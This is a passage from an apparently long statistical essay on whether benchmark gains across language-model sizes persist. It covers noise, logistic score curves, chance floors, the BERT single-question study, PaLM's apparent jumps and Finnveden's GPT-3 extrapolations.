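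Shared noise can also make the correlation between gains more negative if it raises or lowers the small and large models' scores together but does not affect the middle model's. This may be why the smallest Gopher models gave −0.65 rather than −0.5. The scores of the 417-million and 7.1-billion-parameter models have a correlation of 0.26. If that had been zero, the correlation between gains would have been about −0.52. Nearly two-thirds of the covariance between those two sets of scores comes from high school statistics, where both models scored far above chance and the middle model did not.

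## Smooth curves that give zero or negative correlations without noise

Noise can explain the negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, but successive gains can have a correlation of zero, or even close to −1, without any noise. This happens because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, and a task near its highest score can't gain much more, however fast it improved before.

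### A benchmark without noise

Researchers often describe test scores with a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites logistic fits to BIG-bench and MMLU scores as a function of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 38 benchmarks its own curve, with a slope and a difficulty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fits curves to 19 individual tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

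Suppose that every task in an imaginary benchmark follows the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the model's position on a logarithmic scale of size, m is the midpoint, where the score on the task reaches 50%, and k is the slope. One unit of x is a tenfold increase in size. The slope is 3 for every task, so the score on a task rises from 5% to 95% over about two units. The three models are at positions 0, 2 and 4, so each is 100 times as large as the one before.

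| Midpoint | Small model | Middle model | Large model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 1 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 90.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 2 | 0.2% | 50.0% | 99.8% | 49.8 points | 49.8 points |
| 3 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.3% | 4.7 points | 90.5 points |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |

For the tasks with midpoints 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the two gains is −0.998. The score on each of these tasks makes nearly all of its rise between the smallest and largest of the three models, so a larger gain at the first step leaves less to gain at the second.

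Including the tasks with midpoints −1 and 5 changes the correlation to −0.19. The first is almost solved before the comparison starts and the second has hardly begun to improve when it ends, so both have small gains at both steps. Tasks like these push the correlation upwards. Adding two more tasks whose scores do not change at either step raises it to 0.02, and another ten like them would raise it to 0.21.

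None of these additions changed any task's curve. The mix of tasks determined the sign of the correlation, so an analyst who finds a correlation of zero on one benchmark can't assume the same result on another, even for the same models.

Analysts often have good reasons to change the mix of tasks. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) excludes WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense, because scores stayed at chance at every amount of compute, and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because scores fell as compute rose. Neither test could separate better models from worse ones at those sizes. But dropping the imaginary benchmark's two flat tasks would move its correlation from 0.02 back to −0.19.

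### Converting scores to log-odds

Converting p to log-odds turns a logistic curve into a straight line. In the formula above, the log-odds of p are k(x − m), so a task's log-odds rise by k times the difference in x between the models, wherever its midpoint lies. In the imaginary benchmark, every task gains exactly 6 in log-odds at each step, so the near-perfect negative correlation disappears.

With equal slopes, the gains have no variation to correlate. Adding noise to the scores, however little, makes the expected correlation −0.5, as in the noise formula, because both gains share the middle score. One commenter on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* supposed that identical curves with a trace of noise would give a correlation of zero, which would be true if the noise affected each gain separately.

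If tasks improve along straight lines with different slopes, their gains at successive steps are positively correlated. For example, tasks with slopes of 1, 2 and 3 gain 2, 4 and 6 over a step of length 2 and the same over the next, so the correlation is exactly 1. It remains 1 if the steps differ in length, because each task's gain is still proportional to its slope.

The same commenter had hoped to show that noise-free curves could explain Vance's zero correlations. With scores in percentages, the commenter thought the correlation could be positive or negative, depending on how the slopes and midpoints varied. With scores in log-odds, the correlation came out positive "if anything", and the commenter lost confidence in the explanation.

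Vance made a similar argument to another reader, who suggested that tasks had saturated. She replied that if saturation were the cause, using log-odds should have changed the result, and it had not. Her argument holds for noise-free logistic curves that run from 0% to 100%, but it is weaker for curves that have another shape or start at a chance floor.

Shape matters because log-odds straighten only the logistic curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a different formula to twelve benchmarks:

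−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α differ between benchmarks. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, accuracy also follows an S-shaped curve, but an asymmetrical one. For example, a task on such a curve could score 1.1%, 54.5% and 92.1% with three models equally spaced in the logarithm of compute. Its log-odds gains would be 4.7 and 2.3, even though the same formula describes all three scores. The difference between those gains comes from the shape of the curve and doesn't show whether the task has slowed down relative to others.

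### Scores near chance

A chance floor causes a more serious problem. On a four-option test, the chance level has log-odds of −1.10. Until performance on a task starts to improve, its log-odds stay near that value instead of rising in a straight line from far below.

Suppose the tasks in the imaginary benchmark have four answer options, so that their curves run from 25% to 100%. The task with midpoint 1 now gains 4.2 and then 6.0 in log-odds, while the task with midpoint 3 gains 0.2 and then 4.2. The correlation between the two gains is 0.83 over the three central tasks. An analyst could easily mistake this for persistence, even though all the curves have the same slope.

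The remedy is to rescale the scores before taking log-odds:

q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the chance level. A score at chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Krajewski and colleagues rescaled their multiple-choice scores in this way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also corrected for guessing before they converted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to log-odds.

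Rescaling restores the equal gains of 6, but it magnifies noise near chance. On a four-option task, a score of 30% becomes 6.7% after rescaling, with log-odds of −2.64. If noise lowers the score to 26%, the log-odds fall by 1.7, and if it raises the score to 34%, they rise by 0.6. Without rescaling, each change would be about 0.2. The rescaled log-odds are undefined for scores of 25% or below, and a model with a true score of 30% will score that low about one time in six on a task of 100 independent questions.

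Rescaling the Gopher family's MMLU averages reveals what looks like steady progress that the floor had hidden, but it also magnifies noise. The rescaled averages rise by 1.9 in log-odds from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters and by 2.6 from there to 280 billion, or about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in size at both steps. The smallest model, however, scored only 0.7 points above chance, and even with some 14,000 questions its average has a standard error of almost 0.4 points. Moving its score by one standard error changes the first gain to 1.5 or 2.7. The standard error for a task with 100 questions is about twelve times as large, so the rescaled gain on a single task can be almost meaningless.

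The floor is also hard to estimate exactly. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by averaging the scores of ten very small models they trained, using a measure that adjusts for answer length. On ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of mostly four-option science questions, the estimated floors were 29.1% and 21.5%. A score of 30% has rescaled log-odds of −4.4 with the higher floor and −2.1 with the lower one.

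They fitted their curves only to models scoring at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied more. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which concerns a later stage of training, similarly reports more stable fits after leaving out the earliest part of each run. Leaving out noisy scores is harder when comparing successive gains, because excluding the small models near chance would remove most of the first gains in Vance's MMLU comparison.

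Ceilings are uncertain too, because mislabelled or ambiguous questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%. When Krajewski and colleagues estimated the highest possible score by fitting their formula, they got plausible values for three benchmarks, such as 94.7% for LAMBADA, but 77.6% for WinoGrande, which they thought was probably wrong. None of the models used in the fit scored close enough to 100% to show where the ceiling was.

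The correlation of zero that Vance found with her adjusted MMLU scores does not rule out a floor effect. Subtracting 14% left a model at chance with an apparent accuracy of 11%, so tasks that had not started to improve were still on a floor. If she did not also divide by 0.86, as the rescaling formula requires, a perfect score would have become 86%, but this probably made little difference because so few of her scores were near the top.

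The commenter who adjusted PaLM's language scores set the floor 10% below the lowest accuracy in the data and the ceiling 10% closer to perfect accuracy than the highest. This avoids undefined values, but it applies the same range to every task, even though the floor is near 50% for a two-option test and near zero for an exact-answer test such as TriviaQA. The adjustment slightly improved prediction. A separate range for each task might have improved it more, but nobody in the discussion seems to have tried that.

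The commenter also suggested that a single task might combine several sub-tasks, each with its own curve. The sum of those curves need not be logistic, in which case log-odds would not straighten it. Scores on one PaLM task, apparently the one on debugging programs, jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters and then levelled off far below 100%. Another reader guessed that about a third of its questions were solvable and the rest impossible. The same reader thought every other task in that plot looked like part of a logistic curve, but this is weak support for the theory, because with only three model sizes, almost any rising scores will fit some S-shaped curve if its floor and ceiling can vary.

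### Not started, improving or saturated

A more ambitious argument in the same discussion tried to infer the shape of the curves from the correlation. On each task, a model has either not started to improve, is improving, or has saturated at its highest level. With three models in order of size, there are ten possible sequences, and a commenter judged what correlation each would produce:

- If all three models are in the "not started" state, or all three are saturated, the gains are noise and the correlation is slightly negative.
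- If the middle model has not started or has saturated, and one of the others is in a different state, the correlation is zero. There are four such sequences.
- If the middle model is improving, the correlation is positive, because the task gains at both steps. There are four of these as well.

When a task goes from hopeless to saturated within a small range of sizes, two of the three models will rarely be in the improving state at once. That removes three of the positive sequences. The commenter reasoned that the remaining seven should average to about zero, which is what Vance had found.

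The commenter concluded from this that doing a task at all is almost as hard as doing it as well as possible. If so, the zero correlations would be some evidence for a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems quickly advance from limited to very great abilities. More gradual curves should have produced a positive correlation.

The averaging step is faulty because a single sequence has no correlation of its own. A correlation depends on how each task compares with the average. If half the tasks in a benchmark jump only at the first step and half jump only at the second, and all the jumps are the same size, the correlation is −1, even though each task contributes zero according to the list.

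In fact, if no task gains at both steps, the product of each task's two gains is zero, and

covariance of gains = −(average first gain × average second gain)

This is negative whenever the average score rises at both steps. If all jumps are the same size, and 10% of tasks jump at the first step and a different 10% at the second, the correlation is −0.11. With 25% at each step, it is −0.33. Fast transitions therefore give a correlation near zero only if few tasks jump at one of the steps, or if enough other tasks gain at both steps to offset the negative correlation.

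Slow transitions can also give a zero correlation. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and found that ten times as much compute raised the log-odds on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. At that rate, a model would need between seven and eight tenfold increases in compute to climb from 5% to 95% of the range above chance. The middle column of results below applies this slope to the imaginary benchmark, assuming that compute grows in proportion to size. The last column keeps the steep slope of 3 but puts the models at positions 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so each is only about three times as large as the one before.

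| Tasks | Slope 3, hundredfold steps | Slope 0.79, hundredfold steps | Slope 3, threefold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints 1, 2 and 3 | −1.00 | −0.91 | 0.76 |
| Also midpoints −1 and 5 | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Also two tasks that do not move | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

Slower transitions do tend to raise the correlation, as the commenter said, but noise can easily cancel the increase. For the five tasks with a slope of 0.79, noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 points in each score brings the expected covariance to zero, and guessing on 100 four-option questions produces about that much. For all seven tasks, the noise needed is 11.6 points, slightly more than in a score of 50% on 20 questions. Some of the BIG-bench tasks in Vance's data seem to have had about 20 questions.

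The last column shows the effect of coarse spacing. The three steep curves that gave a correlation of −1.00 with hundredfold steps give 0.76 with threefold steps, because the middle of the climb now spans both gains. A correlation between gains can at most show how fast tasks improve relative to the distance between the models. The commenter partly accepted this, noting that comparing models closer in size would reveal much more.

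The slow rate on MMLU-Pro is also consistent with fast transitions on single tasks. The rate describes a whole benchmark across many developers' models, and steep curves with different midpoints average out to a shallower one. *EdgeBench* (2026), a paper on how AI systems learn from real-world environments over time, shows mathematically how jagged curves for single tasks can average into one smooth logistic curve if their midpoints and speeds are similar enough. Testing for sudden jumps would require measuring many model sizes on the same task, with enough questions to distinguish a jump from noise.

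### Limited scores and limited model sizes

Floors and ceilings limit the range of scores. Gwern objected that Vance's models were too close together, which is a limit on the range of model sizes. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Both limits can hide a real pattern, but they need different fixes.

Noise makes up more of the difference in scores between models that are close in size. At the rate that Mertens and colleagues estimated, doubling the compute adds at most about 6 points to the guess-corrected score, and a tenfold increase adds at most about 20. An analyst needs to see how the gains differ between tasks, and those differences would usually be smaller than the gains. The standard error on a 100-question task can be up to 5 points, so comparing models a few doublings apart in size may reveal very little.

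Moving the models further apart reduces this problem but makes it more likely that tasks will go from floor to ceiling in one step, as in the first column of the table. Using many sizes over a wide range is better, with enough questions to measure the smaller gains between neighbouring models. One commenter recommended plotting the actual score on each task for a series of models, which would show where each task starts to improve and levels off.

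Testing more model sizes can't make up for a limited range of scores, because every model gets about the same result on a test that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although the second is much more capable. They also expect that OpenAI's later o1 and o3 models would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande. They combined benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, so that a model at the floor of one test can still show progress on an easier one.

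## The BERT study of single questions

Testing more model sizes shows the shape of a curve more clearly, but if each size is trained only once, every score still depends partly on luck. Researchers can reduce this effect by training each model many times and averaging the results. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, a year before Vance's post, with much smaller models and single questions instead of tasks. They asked whether a question that improved at one step in size was more likely to improve at the next. The correlation was zero at first, as in Vance's plots, but it became positive when they compared only questions on which the middle model did about equally well.

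### Fifty models of each size

The models were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers first pretrain BERT to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Chance affects both stages, for instance through the order of the training examples.

Zhong and colleagues pretrained BERT models in five sizes: MINI (4 layers), SMALL, MEDIUM, BASE and LARGE (24 wider layers). They pretrained each size 10 times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 5 times per task, which gave them 50 models of every size for each of three tasks. The MNLI task is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. QQP tests whether a model can identify questions from the website Quora that mean the same thing, and SST-2 tests whether it can classify sentences from film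 reviews as positive or negative. The pretraining alone took about 3,840 hours on Google's specialised processors, which helps explain why few researchers repeat whole training runs.

With 50 models, it is possible to measure accuracy on a single question. If 30 of the 50 MEDIUM models answer it correctly, MEDIUM's accuracy on that question is 60%. This number has run-to-run noise but no question-sampling noise, because it describes only that question.

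That noise is large enough that two BASE models differing only in their fine-tuning gave different answers to about 8% of MNLI questions, although their overall accuracies differed by just 0.1 points. In a comparison of one BASE model with one LARGE model, LARGE would have done worse on 4.5% of the questions and better on 7%. But two equally accurate models that disagree on 8% of questions can each be the only correct one on up to 4%, so most of the apparent declines from BASE to LARGE could be noise.

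The published variances show how much the averaging helped. For MEDIUM on MNLI, pretraining contributed a variance of 0.014 to the result on a typical question and fine-tuning contributed 0.040. A single model's result therefore has a standard deviation of about 23 points. For the average of all 50 models, the variance is

0.014/10 + 0.040/50 = 0.0022

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Fifty fine-tunings of one pretrained model would have left about 12 points, so the repeated pretraining was worth its cost. The two variances add up to between 0.050 and 0.054 at every size, which fits the earlier assumption that noise is equally large for all three models.

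### Comparing questions with the same middle score

Zhong and colleagues first correlated each question's gain from MINI to MEDIUM with its gain from MEDIUM to LARGE, and found a correlation of zero. They attributed this partly to the floor and ceiling on accuracy. Noise in the MEDIUM score would also have lowered the correlation, but probably not by much. For example, if the true gains had a standard deviation of 15 points, noise of 4.7 points would lower a correlation of zero to about −0.08.

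They then sorted the questions into ten bands by MEDIUM's accuracy and calculated the correlation within each band. The results for MNLI were:

| MEDIUM's accuracy on the question | MINI, MEDIUM, LARGE | SMALL, MEDIUM, BASE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10–20% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 20–30% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 30–40% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 40–50% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 50–60% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 60–70% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
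| 70–80% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 80–90% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 90–100% | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The bands work because the middle score can no longer push the two gains in opposite directions. The gains are y₂ − y₁ and y₃ − y₂, where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the scores of the small, middle and large models. If y₂ is the same for every question in a band, the gains differ only because y₁ and y₃ differ, and

covariance of gains = −(covariance of y₁ and y₃)

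A positive correlation between gains therefore means that, among questions equally hard for MEDIUM, those harder for MINI tended to be easier for LARGE. If questions differed only in a fixed level of difficulty, one would expect those harder for MINI to be harder for LARGE too.

Sorting by the middle score doesn't remove every effect of noise, because the analyst can hold only the observed score fixed. Among questions with an observed MEDIUM accuracy of 50%, some have a true accuracy of 45% and others 55%. Questions with a lower true accuracy for MEDIUM tend to be slightly harder for MINI and LARGE too, so y₁ and y₃ rise and fall together, which lowers the correlation between gains.

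The effect can be large. If model size made no difference to any question, and the questions' true accuracies were spread widely compared with the noise, the correlation within a narrow band would be about −0.5, the same as pure noise gives without bands. The small differences in middle score that remain within a 10-point band also push the correlation down. If the noise is independent across model sizes, it therefore can't explain a positive correlation, and the true correlations are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

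But wrong labels might explain some of the positive correlation. If a question's label is wrong, better models will disagree with it more often, so accuracy on that question will fall at both steps. A few such questions in a band would make its correlation more positive without showing anything useful about how models learn.

The correlations are also too weak to be much use for forecasting. Even the 0.33 in the second column means the first gain accounts for only 11% of the variation in the second gain, and for most bands the figure is 2% to 5%. On most questions the models were always right or always wrong, so most questions fall in the top and bottom bands, where the correlations are lowest.

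Zhong and colleagues concluded that the correlations are stronger between closer sizes. The two columns for MNLI are a good test of this because both use MEDIUM as the middle model. Noise can't explain the difference, because gains between closer sizes are usually smaller, so the same noise should lower their correlation more. The evidence from the other tasks is less consistent. The next table gives simple averages over the ten bands, calculated from the published correlations.

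| Sizes | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINI, SMALL, MEDIUM | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| SMALL, MEDIUM, BASE | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MEDIUM, BASE, LARGE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| MINI, MEDIUM, LARGE | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The widest spacing, in the bottom row, has the lowest average, or very nearly the lowest, on every task. But on SST-2 its average is as high as the one for SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE. The evidence that the correlation is positive is much stronger than the evidence that it depends on spacing. Of the 120 correlations behind the table, 116 are positive and the other four lie between −0.02 and zero.

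### Questions on which larger models do worse

Zhong and colleagues used the same models to test whether larger models truly get worse at some questions. Averaging over 50 models doesn't settle this, because with thousands of questions, accuracy on some will still seem to fall by chance.

To estimate how many declines were false, the study made a comparison in which no real difference could exist. For MINI and LARGE, it put five pretrained models of each size in one group and the other five of each size in another. Both groups have the same mixture of sizes, so any difference between their accuracies on a question is noise. The study then counted how often the difference passed some threshold, such as a fall of 40 points, and compared this count with the number of observed falls from MINI to LARGE that passed it.

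They proved that, if the training runs are independent,

true share of declining questions ≥ expected value of (share of observed falls − share of falls between mixed groups)

Suppose LARGE is truly at least as good as MINI on a question. The mixed comparison swaps half of the LARGE models with half of the MINI models. After the swap, the group standing in for LARGE does no better than before and the group standing in for MINI does no worse, so a large apparent fall is at least as likely as in the real comparison. On average, such questions add at least as many falls to the mixed comparison as to the real one, so any expected excess of falls in the real comparison must come from questions on which LARGE is truly worse.

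On MNLI, accuracy fell by at least 40 points from MINI to LARGE on 4.22% of questions, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups. Subtracting the two shows that accuracy declined on at least 3.87% of questions, while overall accuracy rose by about 10 points. Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest bound, and they estimated that this choice could inflate the bound by about a tenth.

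An earlier version of the calculation gave 6%, but it treated all 50 models of each size as independent, and models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not. If MINI occasionally had a very lucky pretraining run, all five models fine-tuned from it would do well, and the mixed groups would underestimate how often that happens. For the 4% figure, Zhong and colleagues combined each set of five fine-tuned models into one prediction, which left 10 independent results for each size.

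They also tried a standard method, which tests each question separately and then corrects for the number of tests. It gave a lower bound of 1.9% for MINI against LARGE and detected no declines between BASE and LARGE, where the mixed groups gave 1.2%. With only two pretrained models of each size, the standard method detected no declines for either pair, because even a perfect reversal on one question would arise by chance one time in six. The mixed groups still gave 1.9% and 0.4%, because they use the pattern over all the questions.

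The declining questions may simply have wrong labels. To check, the first author labelled 100 questions from each task without knowing which were declining and which were controls. On the declining questions, MINI was almost always right and LARGE almost always wrong.

| Task | Group | Label correct | Label debatable | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Declining | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
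| MNLI | Control | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| QQP | Declining | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP | Control | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Declining | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Control | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

Bad labels were more common among the declining questions but explained only a minority of the declines. In one correctly labelled MNLI example, "He slowed" implies "He stopped moving so quickly". The second author repeated the check with similar results, but neither author found a pattern in the correctly labelled declines. The check covers only falls of at least 90 points, which affected 0.91% of MNLI questions, so it is less clear how many smaller falls come from bad labels.

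### From questions to tasks

There could be some persistence despite Vance's zero correlations, as there was despite the first BERT result. But persistence on questions doesn't necessarily produce persistence on tasks. If the questions that keep improving are spread evenly over many tasks, the tasks' gains will hardly differ. If they are concentrated in a few tasks, the correlation could be stronger for tasks than for questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which groups questions by difficulty because results on single questions are so noisy, also reports that easy and hard questions can at first change in opposite directions, so that a task's average barely moves.

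Holding the middle score fixed also works for tasks, but splitting MMLU's 57 tasks into ten bands would leave only about six in each. A partial correlation is more practical. It uses a straight line to remove whatever the middle score predicts about the other two scores, then correlates what is left. For the three smallest Gopher models on MMLU, this changes the correlation between gains from −0.65 to about −0.27, calculated from the correlations between their scores. Most of the negative correlation therefore came from using the middle score twice. The remainder depends heavily on one task, high school statistics.

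The BERT study is weaker evidence of how large any persistence is in current models. The original BERT-LARGE has about 340 million parameters, fewer than the smallest Gopher model in Vance's comparisons. Each BERT model also learned one task from labelled examples, whereas developers now train a general model and test it on many tasks. Fine-tuning caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining in the BERT study, so the noise in a model without task-specific fine-tuning could be quite different.

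### Later studies of single questions

Most later studies use larger models but control noise less well. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old version of a model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. They generated one answer to each question from each version by always choosing the most probable next token. This makes the answers reproducible, but it doesn't show whether another training run of the new version would have made the same mistakes.

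*Beyond the Mean* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having each version answer every question several times. The method, borrowed from clinical psychology, divides the change in accuracy on a question by its standard error and counts the change as reliable if the ratio exceeds 1.96. It can separate real changes from those caused by random word choice in the answers, but not from those caused by differences between training runs.

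With enough comparisons, many apparent declines disappear under a strict test. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 29,386 questions to 19 models that process both images and text. They compared larger and smaller models from the same family on groups of similar questions. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. Only 16 of these leads were still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while the larger model was significantly ahead in 2,478 comparisons. People who checked a sample of the larger models' errors judged 84% to be genuine mistakes rather than faults in the questions. Bad labels therefore don't explain most of the errors they checked, but a second training run might not repeat those mistakes.

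Selection is a more serious problem in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), which covers 31 models and 1,485 problems. Hakim found 115 problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models of 70 billion or more. He selected these problems because the small models did better on them, but then took the small models' advantage on all 115 as a sign that the effect was systematic.

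Hakim then asked seven models for short answers to these problems. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the small models' fell by 3, which he attributes to large models' tendency to write too much. But regression to the mean would produce changes in the same directions, because the large models had done unusually badly on these problems and the small ones unusually well. On two of the five benchmarks the large models moved ahead of the small ones, which would also be expected if some of the selected problems were ordinary ones on which the large models had done badly by chance. Long answers may well cause errors, but a fairer test would select the problems using some models and measure the effect on other models.

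*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the BERT study. It covers next-word models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. Average accuracy was similar between runs, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. Different runs' answers to the same questions agreed only moderately, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option test where models choose each letter equally often, that score would mean that two runs gave different answers to more than a third of the questions, compared with about a tenth for BERT models from different pretraining runs.

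Van der Wal and colleagues did not correlate gains on single questions, but someone could repeat the test on their models, which predict the next word. The test would have to use the easier benchmarks, because all five sizes scored no better than chance on several of the harder ones.

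## PaLM: jumps on single tasks, an average on trend

Few developers can afford to train their largest models more than once, so a forecaster usually has one score per task at each size and draws a line through them. When Google's researchers introduced PaLM in 2022, they drew a straight line for each BIG-bench task through the scores of the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions, with size on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to 540 billion. The largest model's score jumped above the line on around a quarter of the tasks.

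PaLM's average over 58 BIG-bench tasks was much less surprising. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in their announcement of the model, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, that the average followed a "log-linear behavior", meaning it rose in a straight line against the logarithm of model size.

Vance found almost no correlation between successive gains for the same three models. A straight-line extrapolation is a stronger prediction, because it specifies the size of each task's second gain. It is also more sensitive to noise.

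### Noise in a projected score

If the two steps in size are equally long on the logarithmic scale, the line predicts that a task will gain as much at the second step as at the first. The predicted score is y₂ + (y₂ − y₁), and the observed score differs from it by

surprise = y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁

Statisticians call this a second difference. If the noise in each score is independent with variance σ², the noise in the surprise has variance σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ², three times that of a single gain. The standard deviation of the noise in the surprise is √6·σ, or about 2.45σ.

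For models that guess on 100 four-option questions, σ is 4.3 points and the standard deviation of the surprise is 10.6 points. About 17% of such tasks would land more than 10 points above their lines by chance, and 3% more than 20 points above. PaLM's second step is about 6% longer than its first, which raises the 17% to 18%.

The middle model's score counts twice, so it contributes two-thirds of the noise variance. An apparent jump at 540 billion parameters may therefore be mostly due to an unluckily low score at 62 billion. When a surprise of +15 points is pure noise, the middle score is on average 5 points too low and the other two are each 2.5 points too high. Listing the biggest jumps selects tasks on which the middle model was unlucky, and most of those jumps would shrink if all three models answered new questions.

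The share of false jumps depends heavily on the number of questions. These figures assume 25% accuracy at all three sizes and a normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation for the shortest task.

| Questions in the task | Standard deviation of surprise | Above +10 points by chance | Above +20 points by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.6 points | 33% | 19% |
| 50 | 15.0 points | 25% | 9% |
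| 100 | 10.6 points | 17% | 3% |
| 500 | 4.7 points | 2% | Almost none |

With a threshold of 10 points, noise from question sampling alone would produce apparent jumps on a quarter of tasks if each task had 50 questions, but on very few if each had 500.

BIG-bench tasks vary widely in length. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), the benchmark has 204 tasks, at least two of which seem to have had only 22 questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) set out to re-examine four BIG-bench tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden improvement, but left out figure-of-speech detection because its test set was too small and the variance too high.

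The table may overstate the noise, because all three PaLM models answered the same questions. If half of the noise variance is common to the models, as Wang's rule of thumb implies, the standard deviation for 100 questions falls from 10.6 to 7.5 points and the share above +10 falls from 17% to 9%. Differences between training runs would raise both figures again.

Large departures from trend can occur even when there is hardly any progress to forecast, as with the three smallest Gopher models. On MMLU, a line through the first two scores on each task, adjusted for the unequal steps between models, misses the third score by about zero on average, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points (calculated from the standard deviations and correlation of the gains given earlier). If the misses are roughly normal, the third score is more than 10 points above the line on about a quarter of the tasks and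 more than 20 points above it on about 9%. This share of jumps is similar to PaLM's, although the Gopher models mostly scored close to chance.

Some of these lines give implausible predictions. On the human aging task, scores fell from 21.1% to 12.1%, so the line predicts 0% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model. The model scored 37.2%, an apparent jump of 37 points. The jump would look much smaller against a forecast that accounted for the 25% expected from blind guessing.

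### Counting both sides

Noise produces about as many scores below the line as above it, so an analyst should count both. A list of upward jumps leaves out tasks like the debugging task discussed under *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*. PaLM's score on that task slipped slightly at 540 billion parameters after an earlier jump, so a straight line would have predicted far too high a score.

The average of the tasks' surprises equals the surprise in their average score, so if the average score of a set of tasks falls exactly on its line, the upward and downward surprises in that set must add up to zero. For instance, if a quarter of the tasks beat their lines by an average of 20 points, the rest must fall short by an average of 6.7. This may not hold exactly for PaLM, because the published average covers 58 tasks and the count of jumps covers a larger set, but it does suggest that many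 tasks fell short of their lines too.

Results above and below the trend can cancel out even when noise didn't cause them. On the imaginary benchmark with noise-free S-shaped curves, one task scored 0.0%, 4.7% and 95.3% as model size increased, beating its line by 86 points. Another scored 4.7%, 95.3% and 100.0% and fell short by 86. Both tasks followed the same curve, but the second task's scores rose at a smaller model size.

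The size of a surprise is often more informative than its direction. On a task of 100 four-option questions, question-sampling noise alone could explain a surprise of 12 points, but it would produce one of more than 40 points less than once in 10,000 tasks. A surprise that large needs another explanation, such as a real change in ability, a steep but smooth curve, or unusually large differences between training runs.

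### Finnveden's extrapolations

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden fitted curves to results from all eight sizes of GPT-3, rather than drawing lines through two models, to predict how fast larger models would improve on a range of benchmarks. He added PaLM to his graph in 2022, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*.

Finnveden rescaled each benchmark so that 0 was chance and 1 was his guess of the best possible score. He plotted these scores against GPT-3's loss, its average error at predicting text, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each group of benchmarks. He left PaLM out of the fit. Google had not published a comparable loss for PaLM, so he inferred one from the model's size and its 780 billion tokens of training text.

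PaLM scored above trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It was on trend for common-sense reasoning and reading, and below trend for sentence completion, question answering and Winograd tests, which ask what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden called the average "amusingly right-on-trend" but put little weight on it because his weighting of the benchmarks was "totally arbitrary". SuperGLUE counted no more than Winograd, though he considered it much more robust.

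Equal weights can make an average noisier than one of its parts. If one benchmark has a standard error of 5 points and another has 1 point, their equally weighted average has a standard error of about 2.5. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance would lower that to just below 1. But inverse-variance weighting gives the best estimate only if both tests measure the same thing, and these benchmarks were meant to measure different skills.

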